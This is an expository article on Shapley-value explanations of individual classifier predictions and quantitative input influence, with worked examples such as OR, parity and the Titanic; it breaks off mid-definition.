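# Shapley-based explanations of single classifications and quantitative input influence

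## Explaining one classification by sharing out the change in a prediction

A classifier is a program that takes a list of a case's features, such as a patient's age or the size of a tumour, and returns a score for each label the case could have. The scores usually work as probabilities. Most classifiers learn their rule from data, and the rule often has too many parts for anyone to read. A Shapley-based explanation accounts for one score by giving each feature a number. These numbers add up to the difference between the score for this case and the classifier's average score. The method for dividing the difference, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, comes from coalitional game theory, the study of how players can split what they earn together.

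Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions. In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick published a related family of measures, quantitative input influence (QII), without citing Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Explanations of this kind became common only after 2017, when Scott Lundberg released the software library SHAP.

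### One instance, one score

Štrumbelj and Kononenko begin with the example of an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The survival rate in the data is 32%, but a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent of one another once the outcome is known, gives her a 67% chance of survival. They want to explain how much each of the three facts about her moved the score. Being female raised it, while travelling third class lowered it and being an adult lowered it slightly.

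A naive Bayes prediction is easy to divide among its features. The model multiplies one factor per feature, so taking logarithms gives a sum with one term per feature, and each term is that feature's contribution. A neural network has no such sum, and neither does a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted a procedure that uses only inputs and outputs, so that it works on any classifier. They wanted this partly because people who replace one model with a better one of another type would otherwise have to learn a new style of explanation, and could not compare how the two models treat the same case.

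The instance $x$ is the case being explained, and its feature values are $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The analyst picks one label, normally the one the classifier predicts, and $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for that label. The task is to give each feature a number that measures how much its value moved $f(x)$.

Global importance ranks the features over a whole data set rather than explaining one classification. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, derived an exact formula for naive Bayes models in which a feature's contributions average to zero over the population, so a feature that strongly raises the prediction for some instances must lower it for others. For a global ranking they therefore average the absolute sizes of the contributions, and that average does not show whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction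 for a particular passenger.

The contributions explain the model's prediction, not the world that the data describe. In one of Štrumbelj and Kononenko's artificial data sets, the label depends on whether an odd number of the first three features equal 1. Logistic regression cannot learn this because it can only weigh features separately. When they explained one of its predictions, they found that the feature values had no significant influence, which is correct for the model but would be badly wrong as a description of the data. Similarly, a large contribution from being female in the Titanic example describes a fitted classifier and does not establish why anybody survived.

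### Masking one feature at a time

An obvious way to measure what a feature value contributes is to mask it and see how much the score changes. Most classifiers need a value for every feature, so masking means replacing the actual value with values from a reference distribution (a stated list of possible values and their probabilities) and averaging the resulting scores.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko knew of two earlier general methods. *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, presented one, and *Contact personalization using a score understanding method* (2008), by Lemaire, Feraud and Voisine, presented the other. According to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, the two methods differ in several respects but share a basic approach. They mask feature $i$ while every other feature keeps its value, then subtract the average masked score from the original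 score for $x$. The difference is the contribution of feature $i$. With $n$ features, this requires only $n$ such averages, so it takes little computation.

Masking one input at a time also fails on a very small example, a classifier that computes the logical OR of two binary inputs. For the instance (1, 1), the result is 1. Masking either input leaves the result unchanged, because the other input is enough to make it 1. Both inputs therefore receive a contribution of zero, even though the result depends on them.

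Zero is the correct answer to the question "how much would the score change if this value alone were unknown?", which is the right question for some purposes. Unary QII, the simplest measure in the 2016 family, also replaces one input alone. Štrumbelj and Kononenko are therefore a little quick to call the zeros an incorrect explanation. But the zeros are wrong as shares of the change in the prediction. Something about the instance makes the score for (1, 1) higher than the average score over all inputs, and two zeros cannot add up to that difference.

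Masking one feature at a time can mislead when features are redundant. If either of two blood test results is enough for a model to classify a patient as ill, masking just one leaves the other in place, and both look useless. Štrumbelj and Kononenko warn of serious errors whenever feature values depend on one another within a class, most clearly with OR-like rules. One-feature masking does little harm when contributions simply add up. Lemaire and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that learning one more feature value changes a naive Bayes model's expected log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities) by the same amount whatever else is already known. They also compared their exact Shapley values with the weight of evidence, an older measure that compares the odds with and without a feature. On ten data sets, the two measures ranked the features of an instance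 almost alike, with an average rank correlation between 0.82 and 1.00, where 1 means the same order. They point out that some of this agreement may arise because both measures multiply by the same feature weights.

The R package *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models* offers the method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko under the name EXPLAIN and the 2010 method under the name IME. According to its documentation, EXPLAIN is fast but may miss explanations that the model expresses redundantly, while IME is slower because it samples from all subsets of the features.

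### Games, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

If the second input hides the effect of the first, the analyst also has to examine the first input with the second masked. In general, the analyst has to examine each feature with every possible subset of the others. Coalitional game theory provides the vocabulary for this.

Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ be the set of features, which take the part of players. A coalition is a subset $S$ of $N$. A game is a rule $v$ that gives every coalition a number $v(S)$, its worth, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ for the empty coalition. To turn a prediction into a game, let the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, mask the rest, and measure how far the average score has moved from where it stood with everything masked:

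$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, Z_{N \setminus S})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(Z)\big].$$

Here $Z$ is a random draw from the reference distribution, and the hybrid instance $(x_S, Z_{N \setminus S})$ takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the others from $Z$. The second term is the base value, the average score with every feature masked. The worth of the full coalition $N$ is therefore $f(x)$ minus the base value, and the Shapley values divide this difference among the features.

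When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the worth changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the feature's marginal contribution to $S$. One-feature masking measures only the marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other features, as if the feature always joined last.

A feature's contribution can depend heavily on the order in which features are added. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* explains a random forest's prediction for another Titanic passenger, an eight-year-old boy in first class whose ticket cost 72. His age raised the predicted chance of survival in every order tried, but the contributions of his fare and class were positive in some orders and negative in others. There is no reason to prefer one order over the rest.

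The Shapley value removes the dependence by averaging over all of them. Write $O$ for an order of the $n$ features and $\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)$ for the set of features that come before $i$ in it. Then the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \Big[ v\big(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)\big) \Big],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders. For the boy on the Titanic, an average over 25 random orders gave his age a value of 0.2525, his class 0.0246 and his fare 0.0140.

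Many orders repeat the same comparison, because the marginal contribution of $i$ depends on which features came before it and not on how they lined up. If $S$ has $s$ members, they can arrange themselves in $s!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining $n - s - 1$ features in $(n-s-1)!$ ways after it. Collecting equal terms gives the subset formula:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!} \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big].$$

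The two formulas always give the same value. With ten features, the permutation formula has 3,628,800 terms and the subset formula has 512. But the number of terms in the subset formula doubles with each added feature, so people usually estimate the value from a random sample of orders.

Averaging over orders looks like one reasonable choice among many. Shapley's theorem makes it more than that. He laid down four conditions, or axioms, for a fair division and proved that exactly one division meets them all, namely the one above:

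- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to the worth of the full coalition, here the gap between the prediction and the base value.
- Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, a feature's value in it is the sum of its values in the two. For a model whose output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, one can explain each part and add the results.

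Štrumbelj and Kononenko rely mainly on the first three axioms. Efficiency puts the contributions on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare across instances and models. Assigning zero contribution to both inputs in 1 OR 1 violates efficiency.

### The OR example with every coalition counted

Suppose that a masked input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Of the four possible input pairs, three give the result 1, so the base value is 3/4. If either input keeps its value of 1, the result is certain to be 1, and the worth of that input alone is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The pair together also makes the result certain, and its worth is again 1/4. There are two orders in which the inputs can join:

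| Order of joining | Marginal contribution of input 1 | Marginal contribution of input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2, then 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Whichever input joins first raises the prediction from 3/4 to 1, and whichever joins last adds nothing. Masking one feature at a time gives only the zero in each column. The Shapley value averages that zero with the 1/4 in the same column, so each input gets 1/8, and the two shares add up to the full change of 1/4.

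Štrumbelj and Kononenko reach the same shares by a different calculation. Each input alone accounts for a change of 1/4 in the prediction, which would add up to 1/2, but together they account for only 1/4. Their method treats the difference as an interaction of −1/4 and assigns half of it to each input, so each input's share is 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

### What it means for the numbers to be faithful

An explanation can divide the change in a prediction into shares that add up correctly and still mislead the reader. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the model's actual behaviour, whether or not it looks plausible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give a slightly different informal definition, accuracy about the reasoning process behind a prediction. They found no consistent formal definition in the literature, only tests that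 differ from paper to paper. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input where the two don't match, and every method would fail a yes-or-no standard.

It is safer to say that Shapley-based explanations describe a classifier's behaviour than to say they describe its reasoning. The calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so two classifiers with the same score on every possible input receive the same Shapley values under the same reference distribution, however differently they compute those scores. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers often assume that models with the same predictions must also reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the distinction between behaviour and reasoning disappears, but Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption is valid.

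A sampling procedure can estimate $\phi_i(v)$ as closely as anyone likes, but a close estimate shows only that the arithmetic is sound, not that $v$ was the right game to use. Lemaire and colleagues' naive Bayes formula has no sampling error, yet they still had to decide whether to share out the log-odds or the probability. They chose the log-odds, partly because that choice makes an exact formula possible. Using the probability defines another game on the same model, with different values that are just as exact. Štrumbelj and Kononenko mainly measured approximation error and running time, and called the usefulness of the explanations "a more subjective matter".

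The axioms also leave faithfulness open, because they govern only how to divide a game's worth, not how much a reader can recover from the division. For example, a second scorer on two binary inputs, $g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_2$, has a score of 1 at (1, 1) and a base value of 3/4, both the same as for OR. Each input adds 1/8 in either order, so the Shapley values are 1/8 and 1/8, and the explanation is identical to the one for OR. But switching one input from 1 to 0 lowers the score to 3/4 under $g$ and leaves it unchanged under OR. Reading "1/8" as "this input is holding the score up" is therefore correct for $g$ but not for OR.

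Štrumbelj and Kononenko claim that the first three axioms together guarantee that the contributions reflect any effect a feature has on the output. This is too strong, because the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature without effect but doesn't prevent a feature whose effects cancel from also getting zero. Let the score be 0 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0), 1/3 at (0, 1) and 0 at (0, 0), and explain the instance (1, 1) with uniform masking. Input 1 raises the average score by 1/6 when it is added before input 2 and lowers it by 1/6 when it is added after. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, although changing it from 1 to 0 would move the score from 0 to 1/3.

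The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* attributes the difficulty to the method's origin in cooperative game theory. That theory is used to split a payoff among players, whereas someone examining a model wants to know how the variables affect the prediction. When those effects are not additive, a fair split can describe them poorly. The chapter therefore advises caution in interpreting the attributions for the Titanic boy's fare and class, because their effects interact.

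Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation's agreement with human intuition plausibility. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they could tell from sensible-looking highlights that the answer is right. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Neither good user performance nor a favourable opinion from the people who read the explanations is therefore evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg most fear an explanation that is convincing but false, for instance one shown to a judge who is weighing a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

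The OR example can make explanations seem easier to judge by intuition than they usually are. Anyone can see that assigning zero to both inputs is an odd explanation of 1 OR 1, but only because the whole truth table has four rows. Nobody has the equivalent table for a random forest, and anyone who did would not need the explanation.

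## The Štrumbelj–Kononenko method

Štrumbelj and Kononenko write their 2010 definition as if the classifier's score were known for every combination of feature values. Each feature has a finite number of possible values, and the definition averages the score over all combinations of them. It does not consider the order in which features are added. The Shapley value appears only later, in a theorem about a procedure that they justify on other grounds.

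### The prediction difference

The analyst first chooses a class label, which need not be the predicted one. For the Titanic passenger, the analyst could also explain the score for not surviving. Switching labels only reverses the sign of every contribution when there are two classes whose probabilities add up to 1. With three or more classes, it can change the explanation entirely, because a feature value that greatly lowers the score of one class may not affect the score of another.

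The prediction difference $\Delta(S)$ is the game $v$ of the previous section with a particular reference distribution, one that gives every combination of feature values the same probability. It is the average score with the features in $S$ fixed, minus the average score with nothing fixed:

$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|A_{N \setminus S}|} \sum_{y \in A_{N \setminus S}} f(x_S, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{y \in A} f(y),$$

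where $A$ is the set of all possible instances and $A_{N \setminus S}$ is the set of all combinations of values for the features outside $S$.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose the uniform distribution because they did not want to assume in advance that some values matter more than others. The base value can therefore be far from the average in the data. In the Titanic example, half of the possible combinations describe children, however few children were on board, so the average score over all combinations need not be close to the passengers' 32% survival rate.

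### Splitting the difference into interactions

There are $2^n$ prediction differences, one per subset, and the explanation has room for only $n$ numbers. To get from one to the other, Štrumbelj and Kononenko write each prediction difference as a sum of terms, one for every subset of $S$:

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{W \subseteq S} I(W), \qquad I(\varnothing) = 0.$$

The term $I(W)$ is the interaction of the features in $W$, the part of the change that appears only once all of them have their actual values. Writing $\Delta$ in this way assumes nothing about the classifier, because the equation always has exactly one solution, which one can build up from the smallest subsets. For a single feature, $I(\{i\}) = \Delta(\{i\})$. For a pair,

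$$I(\{i,j\}) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\}),$$

and for larger subsets one again subtracts everything that the smaller subsets already account for.

For 1 OR 1, the interaction between the inputs was −1/4, because either input alone settles the result. For 1 AND 1, the interaction is positive, because the result depends on both inputs being 1. The score at (1, 1) is 1 and the base value is 1/4. Fixing one input at 1 raises the average score to 1/2, a change of 1/4. Fixing both produces a change of 3/4, and subtracting the two individual changes of 1/4 leaves an interaction of 1/4.

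Each feature then receives an equal share of every interaction it belongs to:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{W \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{I(W \cup \{i\})}{|W| + 1}.$$

Under AND, each input's contribution is its own 1/4 plus half of the joint 1/4, or 3/8. The contributions add up to $\Delta(N)$ because the method divides each interaction completely among its inputs, and the interactions add up to $\Delta(N)$.

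Štrumbelj and Kononenko defend the equal shares by saying that the features in an interaction are equally responsible for it, since it would not exist without them. But even if two features are both necessary for an effect, they may not deserve equal credit for its size. The theorem that follows provides a better defence.

### Why the equal shares are the Shapley value

Theorem 2 of the 2010 paper states that the contributions $\varphi_i$ are the Shapley values of the game $\Delta$. Most of the proof consists of counting. Since $\Delta(\varnothing) = 0$, the function $\Delta$ qualifies as a game. Štrumbelj and Kononenko then solve for the interactions,

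$$I(W) = \sum_{Q \subseteq W} (-1)^{|W| - |Q|} \Delta(Q),$$

which one can prove by induction, and substitute the solution into the formula for $\varphi_i$. The result is a long sum in which each prediction difference turns up many times, with alternating signs and different divisors.

To collect the terms, take a coalition $S$ of $s$ features that does not include $i$, and count the appearances of $\Delta(S \cup \{i\})$. It appears in the interaction of every set that contains $S \cup \{i\}$. Such a set has $a$ further members from among the remaining $k = n - s - 1$ features, and there are $\binom{k}{a}$ ways to pick them. The term's sign is $(-1)^a$, and the equal split divides it by the size of the set, $s + 1 + a$. The total coefficient is therefore

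$$\sum_{a=0}^{k} \frac{(-1)^a \binom{k}{a}}{s + 1 + a} = \int_0^1 t^{s} (1-t)^{k}\, dt = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

The first equality comes from expanding $(1-t)^k$ and integrating term by term. The integral is a beta function, and its standard value in factorials is the weight in the subset formula for the Shapley value. The term $\Delta(S)$, where $S$ does not contain $i$, has the same coefficient with a minus sign, because each of these sets has one more feature beyond $S$ than beyond $S \cup \{i\}$. Pairing the two terms gives the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, multiplied by the Shapley weight.

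One can check the count by hand for three features. The term $\Delta(\{1\})$ appears in the value of feature 1 once with weight 1 from the feature's own interaction, twice with weight −1/2 from the two pairs that include it, and once with weight 1/3 from the interaction of all three. The total is 1/3, which matches the fraction of orders in which feature 1 comes first.

Shapley's axioms give a shorter derivation of the same result. One can treat each interaction as a separate game in which a coalition is worth $I(W)$ if it contains every member of $W$ and zero otherwise. Features outside $W$ add nothing to any coalition, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The features in $W$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal values, and efficiency makes those values add up to $I(W)$. The game $\Delta$ is the sum of these games, so by additivity each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its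 shares. Dividing an interaction unequally would therefore violate at least one axiom. This argument relies on additivity, the one axiom that Štrumbelj and Kononenko did not interpret in their 2010 paper.

### Three-feature parity

Under parity, or exclusive-or, the whole change in the prediction is attributed to a single interaction, the one among all the features. Suppose the score is 1 when an odd number of three binary features equal 1, and 0 otherwise, and the instance to explain is (1, 1, 1). Four of the eight possible instances have odd parity, so the base value is 1/2. Fixing one or two features leaves the average at 1/2, because odd and even results are equally common as long as one feature is free. Every coalition of fewer than three features is therefore worth 0. Fixing all three raises the score to 1, so $\Delta(N) = 1/2$.

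All the interactions are zero except $I(\{1,2,3\}) = 1/2$, which is split equally among the three features, so each receives 1/6. Averaging over orders gives the same number because the last feature to join adds 1/2, the others add nothing, and each feature comes last in two of the six orders.

In *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) applies EXPLAIN, which masks one feature at a time, to the same parity rule. He adds a fourth, irrelevant feature and explains an instance that a perfect classifier assigns to its class with probability 1. Masking any of the three relevant features lowers that probability to 0.5, so each gets a contribution of 0.5, and the irrelevant feature gets zero. EXPLAIN thus picks out the right features but overstates their contributions, which add up to 1.5, three times the actual change from the base value. For OR, masking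 one feature at a time understated the contributions.

The equal split discards information about where a contribution came from, which is why OR and the additive scorer $g$ received identical explanations in the previous section. The same happens with parity and a scorer that simply averages its three inputs, $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3$. This scorer also has a base value of 1/2 and a score of 1 at (1, 1, 1), and each of its features also receives 1/6:

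| | Parity | Average of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction of each single feature | 0 | 1/6 |
| Interaction of each pair | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction of all three | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contribution of each feature | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The interactions distinguish the two scorers, but the contributions do not. Štrumbelj and Kononenko planned future work on an efficient way to also identify the most important individual interactions.

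### Retraining the classifier or querying it

The 2010 method only queries a trained classifier, submitting inputs and collecting scores. *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja, 2009) presented an earlier version that also considered all subsets of features but defined the prediction difference differently. In that version, to find the worth of $S$, the analyst retrains the classifier on only the features in $S$, classifies the instance with this smaller model, and subtracts the score of a model that uses no features.

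Retraining avoids running through replacement values. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so the analyst must train 1,024 models whether each feature has two possible values or fifty. The exact 2010 definition requires a score for every possible instance, which means 1,024 scores for ten binary features but almost ten million for ten features with five values each. However, random sampling can greatly reduce this number, and computing a score usually takes far less time than training a model. Štrumbelj and Kononenko abandoned retraining mainly because it requires the learning algorithm and the original training data, so it can't be used when only the finished classifier is available.

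The two versions also measure different things. Suppose that two binary features always equal the label in the training data, that both labels are equally common, and that the classifier uses only the first feature. For an instance where both features equal 1, the 2010 definition gives the first feature 1/2 and the second 0, because changing the second never changes the score. Retraining gives each feature 1/4, because a model trained on either feature alone classifies as well as a model trained on both.

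The 1/4 for the second feature is a reasonable measure of what the learning algorithm could learn from that feature, but it is wrong as an explanation of this classifier, which ignores the feature. Querying is therefore more faithful for explaining a result that a particular classifier has already given. However, it relies on scores for combinations such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data and on which nobody has checked the classifier. For three-feature parity with uniform inputs, retraining and querying give the same result if the learning algorithm works perfectly. One or two of the features alone don't predict the parity, so a model trained on them gives a score of 1/2, as averaging does.

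A few classifiers can leave out a feature without retraining or replacement values. *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013) describes one, a probabilistic radial basis function network, which models each class as a mixture of multidimensional bell curves. Removing a feature from such a curve leaves a bell curve with one fewer dimension. One can therefore delete the feature's entries from the model's parameters and compute the model's exact prediction from the remaining features.

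Statisticians had already combined retraining with the Shapley value for a different purpose. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used it to compare the importance of predictors in a linear regression when the predictors are strongly correlated. Such correlations distort the coefficients and can make a useful predictor appear to reduce the fit. Their method divides $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, among the predictors. The worth of a set of predictors is the $R^2$ of a regression on those predictors alone, so every coalition requires a new fit. According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland had divided $R^2$ in the same way in 1991 without recognising that they were using the Shapley value.

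One of Pintér's examples has three predictors, the first of which is uncorrelated with the outcome and explains none of its variance alone. Adding it to a regression on the second predictor still raises the explained share from 1/4 to 1/3. The Shapley values of the three predictors are about 0.02, 0.17 and 0.21, and add up to the full model's $R^2$ of 0.40. Shapley values in such a regression game cannot be negative, because adding a predictor never worsens a least-squares fit to the same data. Contributions to a single prediction can be positive or negative, since fixing a feature at its actual value may lower the score. The regression game also concerns how well a model fits a whole data set, so it cannot explain why one passenger got a score of 67%.

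### Regression, other input distributions and additive models

*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) presents one method for both classifiers and regression models, which predict a quantity such as a price. Including regression needs no new theory, because the interactions and Theorem 2 don't require the output to lie between 0 and 1.

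They also replace the uniform distribution with a general distribution $p$ over instances. The starting point is now the expected prediction given that the features in $S$ have their values from $x$. To make this easier to compute, they restrict $p$ to distributions in which the features are independent of one another, and the prediction difference becomes

$$\Delta(S) = \sum_{w} p(w) \big[ f(x_S, w_{N \setminus S}) - f(w) \big].$$

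Each $w$ is a complete instance in which the values of the features in $S$ are replaced with those from $x$. If $w$ is (2, 4, 6), $x$ is (3, 5, 7) and $S$ contains the first and third features, the hybrid instance is (3, 4, 7). If the features were not independent, the formula would generally differ from the expected prediction that Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from, because the fixed values would carry information about the other features that the formula does not use.

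The input distribution can change the contributions greatly, even when the features are independent and the classifier stays the same. If each of OR's two inputs equals 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the base value rises from 0.75 to 0.99. For the instance (1, 1), this leaves 0.01 to divide between the inputs, and each input's contribution falls from 0.125 to 0.005.

For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, the whole calculation reduces to one line. Fixing feature $i$ replaces its mean with its actual value, which changes the average prediction by the same amount whatever else the analyst has fixed. There are no interactions between features, and the contribution is

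$$\varphi_i = \beta_i \big( x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i] \big),$$

the weight times the difference between the value and its mean. Statisticians already knew this quantity as the situational importance of the value. In the example that Štrumbelj and Kononenko give, the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, and both features are uniform between −1 and 1, so their means are zero. At (1/2, 1/3) the contributions are 1 and −1. The prediction is 4, exactly the base value, but only because the two contributions cancel.

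The same reasoning applies to every additive model, one whose output is a sum of separate functions $f_i(x_i)$. The contribution of feature $i$ is then $f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)]$. For these models, masking one feature at a time gives the same contributions with less computation. However, whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. Logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability, so an analyst who explains its probabilities will generally find interactions between features.

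To give an overview of a whole model, Štrumbelj and Kononenko average the contributions of a feature value over all instances that have it. In principle this means averaging over instances, orders and replacement values together, but most of the calculation disappears. When the features are independent, a hybrid of two random instances has the same distribution as a single random instance, so every order leads to the same average. The mean contribution of value $q$ of feature $i$ is

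$$\psi_i(q) = \sum_x p(x) \big[ f(x \text{ with } x_i = q) - f(x) \big],$$

which involves replacing only one feature. For an additive model, $\psi_i(q)$ equals the contribution of $q$ in every instance. One can then plot $\psi_i$ for each feature, look up the values of any instance on the plots, and add them to the base value to get the prediction. In a later chapter, *Explaining the Predictions of an Arbitrary Prediction Model*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko call a chart that leaves some of the addition to its reader a quasi-nomogram.

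Interactions can make such a plot misleading. In the parity example, the value 1 contributes 1/6 in instances of class 1 and −1/6 in the others, so its mean contribution is zero, as is that of the value 0. All three plots are flat, although the model depends on all three features. To measure a feature's importance, Štrumbelj and Kononenko also plot the standard deviation of the differences inside the sum. This standard deviation is about 0.71 for each parity feature.

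## Quantitative input influence

Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain one score at a time. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, also wanted to explain how a system treats whole groups of people, such as the women who apply for a job. They assume an auditor who has the data set the system operates on and can submit any input and see the result, but cannot look inside the system. The auditor wants to know which inputs the system used and how much each mattered. The answers would go into a transparency report for the person concerned, a regulator or the public.

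### Correlated inputs and the moving company

Their main example is a moving company that uses an automated system to help select workers. The system's inputs include an applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. Men can lift more on average, so the two inputs are correlated with each other and with being hired. If the company hires few women, these correlations alone don't show whether the system uses gender or lifting ability. The difference matters in American discrimination law, because a company may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

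To find out, the auditor replaces the gender of every female applicant with a random value, leaves the other inputs alone and runs the system again. The share of women it selects stays the same. She then restores gender and replaces lifting ability with random values from the whole applicant pool, and the share rises. She concludes that lifting ability, not gender, influences how many women the system selects. The method works because a randomly drawn gender carries no information about how much the applicant can lift.

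Datta and colleagues call these measures causal, but they cover only the causal effect of the system's inputs on its output. Gender also affects how much people can lift, and the experiment excludes this effect by keeping lifting ability fixed while replacing gender. This is appropriate for finding out whether the system uses gender, but not for finding out whether the company would have hired a particular woman had she been a man. In *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*, Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) explicitly make the underlying assumption that no input causally depends on another, and concede that this makes their analysis somewhat less general.

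### Unary QII for individuals, groups and gaps between groups

Let $c(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to person $x$, with 1 for a positive decision and 0 for a negative one. Let $X$ be a random person from the population and $U$ a second random person, drawn independently. Write $X_{-i}U_i$ for the hybrid that takes input $i$ from $U$ and everything else from $X$. The quantity of interest $Q$ is the property of the system's output that the auditor wants to explain. The unary QII of input $i$ is the change in this quantity when the auditor redraws the input:

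$$\iota_Q(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

For one person's outcome, $Q$ is the probability that person $x$ receives a positive decision, and the influence is

$$\iota^x_{\text{ind}}(i) = c(x) - \Pr\big[c(x_{-i}U_i) = 1\big].$$

To explain the decision that the person actually received, whether positive or negative, the auditor instead uses the probability of keeping that decision. The influence is then the probability that redrawing input $i$ changes the decision,

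$$\iota^x_{\text{act}}(i) = \Pr\big[c(x_{-i}U_i) \neq c(x)\big],$$

or in other words, the probability that the input is pivotal. With only two labels, the two measures are equal for anyone with a positive decision and have opposite signs for everyone else.

Averaging the probability of being pivotal over the population measures how important an input is to the classifier overall. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) adopts this average as its measure of causal influence. This average resembles permutation importance, an older measure of how much accuracy the classifier loses when a feature's values are shuffled across the data set. But the QII average counts changed decisions rather than new errors, so the auditor doesn't need to know which decisions were correct.

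For a group $Y$, such as the female applicants, $Q$ is the share of the group that receives a positive decision. In the moving company example, the women's lifting ability has a negative influence on this share, because redrawing it raises the share. The influence on a group is the average of the individual influences $\iota^x_{\text{ind}}(i)$ over its members, so opposite effects can cancel out. If redrawing gender made some women lose the job and just as many others get it, its influence on the share of women hired would be zero even though the system uses gender. A careful auditor would therefore also average the probability that gender is pivotal for each woman, since probabilities are never negative and so cannot cancel out.

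The auditor can also ask what causes a gap between groups. The quantity of interest is then the absolute difference between the rates of positive decisions inside and outside the group:

$$Q_{\text{disp}} = \big|\Pr[c = 1 \mid X \in Y] - \Pr[c = 1 \mid X \notin Y]\big|.$$

American employment practice is to compare selection rates by their ratio, with 80% as the usual threshold. Datta and colleagues use the difference between the rates because the ratio becomes unstable when the rates are low. An input has positive influence if redrawing it narrows this difference.

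According to Datta and colleagues, an input with a high influence on the gap both causes the gap and is a proxy, meaning that it is associated with membership of the group. However, an input can have a high influence without being a proxy on its own. Suppose two binary inputs are always equal for men and always different for women, with 0 and 1 equally common in each group. A classifier that accepts everyone whose inputs are equal accepts all the men and none of the women. Redrawing either input gives everyone a 50% chance of acceptance, so the gap falls from 1 to 0 and each input has the highest possible influence. But each input alone is independent of gender, so only the pair is a proxy.

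QII does not determine whether using a proxy is unfair. Standardised test scores, for example, can be a proxy for several protected attributes, yet most people accept their use in university admissions. Datta and colleagues therefore describe QII as a diagnostic tool and leave judgements of fairness to law and policy.

### Replacing several inputs together

Unary QII masks one input at a time, so it misses influence that several inputs have only together. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives a positive decision only to people who are old and have a high income. If a young person with a low income is given a random age, they are still rejected because of their income. If they are given a random income instead, they are still rejected because of their age. Both inputs therefore have zero influence, although changing both could reverse the decision. This is the OR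 example again, since being young or having a low income is enough for a rejection.

The problem is common in practice. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the adult data set, a sample of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They computed the influence of each input on the outcomes of 19,537 people. For more than half of them, each input on its own had zero influence. This is probably partly because they measured changes in the label. A new value can change a classifier's score without moving it across the threshold between the two labels, and a measure based on the score, such as Štrumbelj and Kononenko's, would reflect that change.

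Set QII extends the definition to a set $S$ of inputs that the auditor redraws together:

$$\iota_Q(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S).$$

All the new values in $U_S$ come from the same random person, so redrawing breaks the correlations between the inputs in $S$ and those outside it but preserves the correlations within $S$. Suppose half the population is old and half has a high income. If age and income are independent, redrawing both gives the young person on a low income a 1/4 chance of a positive decision. If all old people have high incomes and all young people have low ones, the chance is 1/2.

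The marginal QII of input $i$ over a set $S$ is the further change when the auditor redraws $i$ in addition to $S$:

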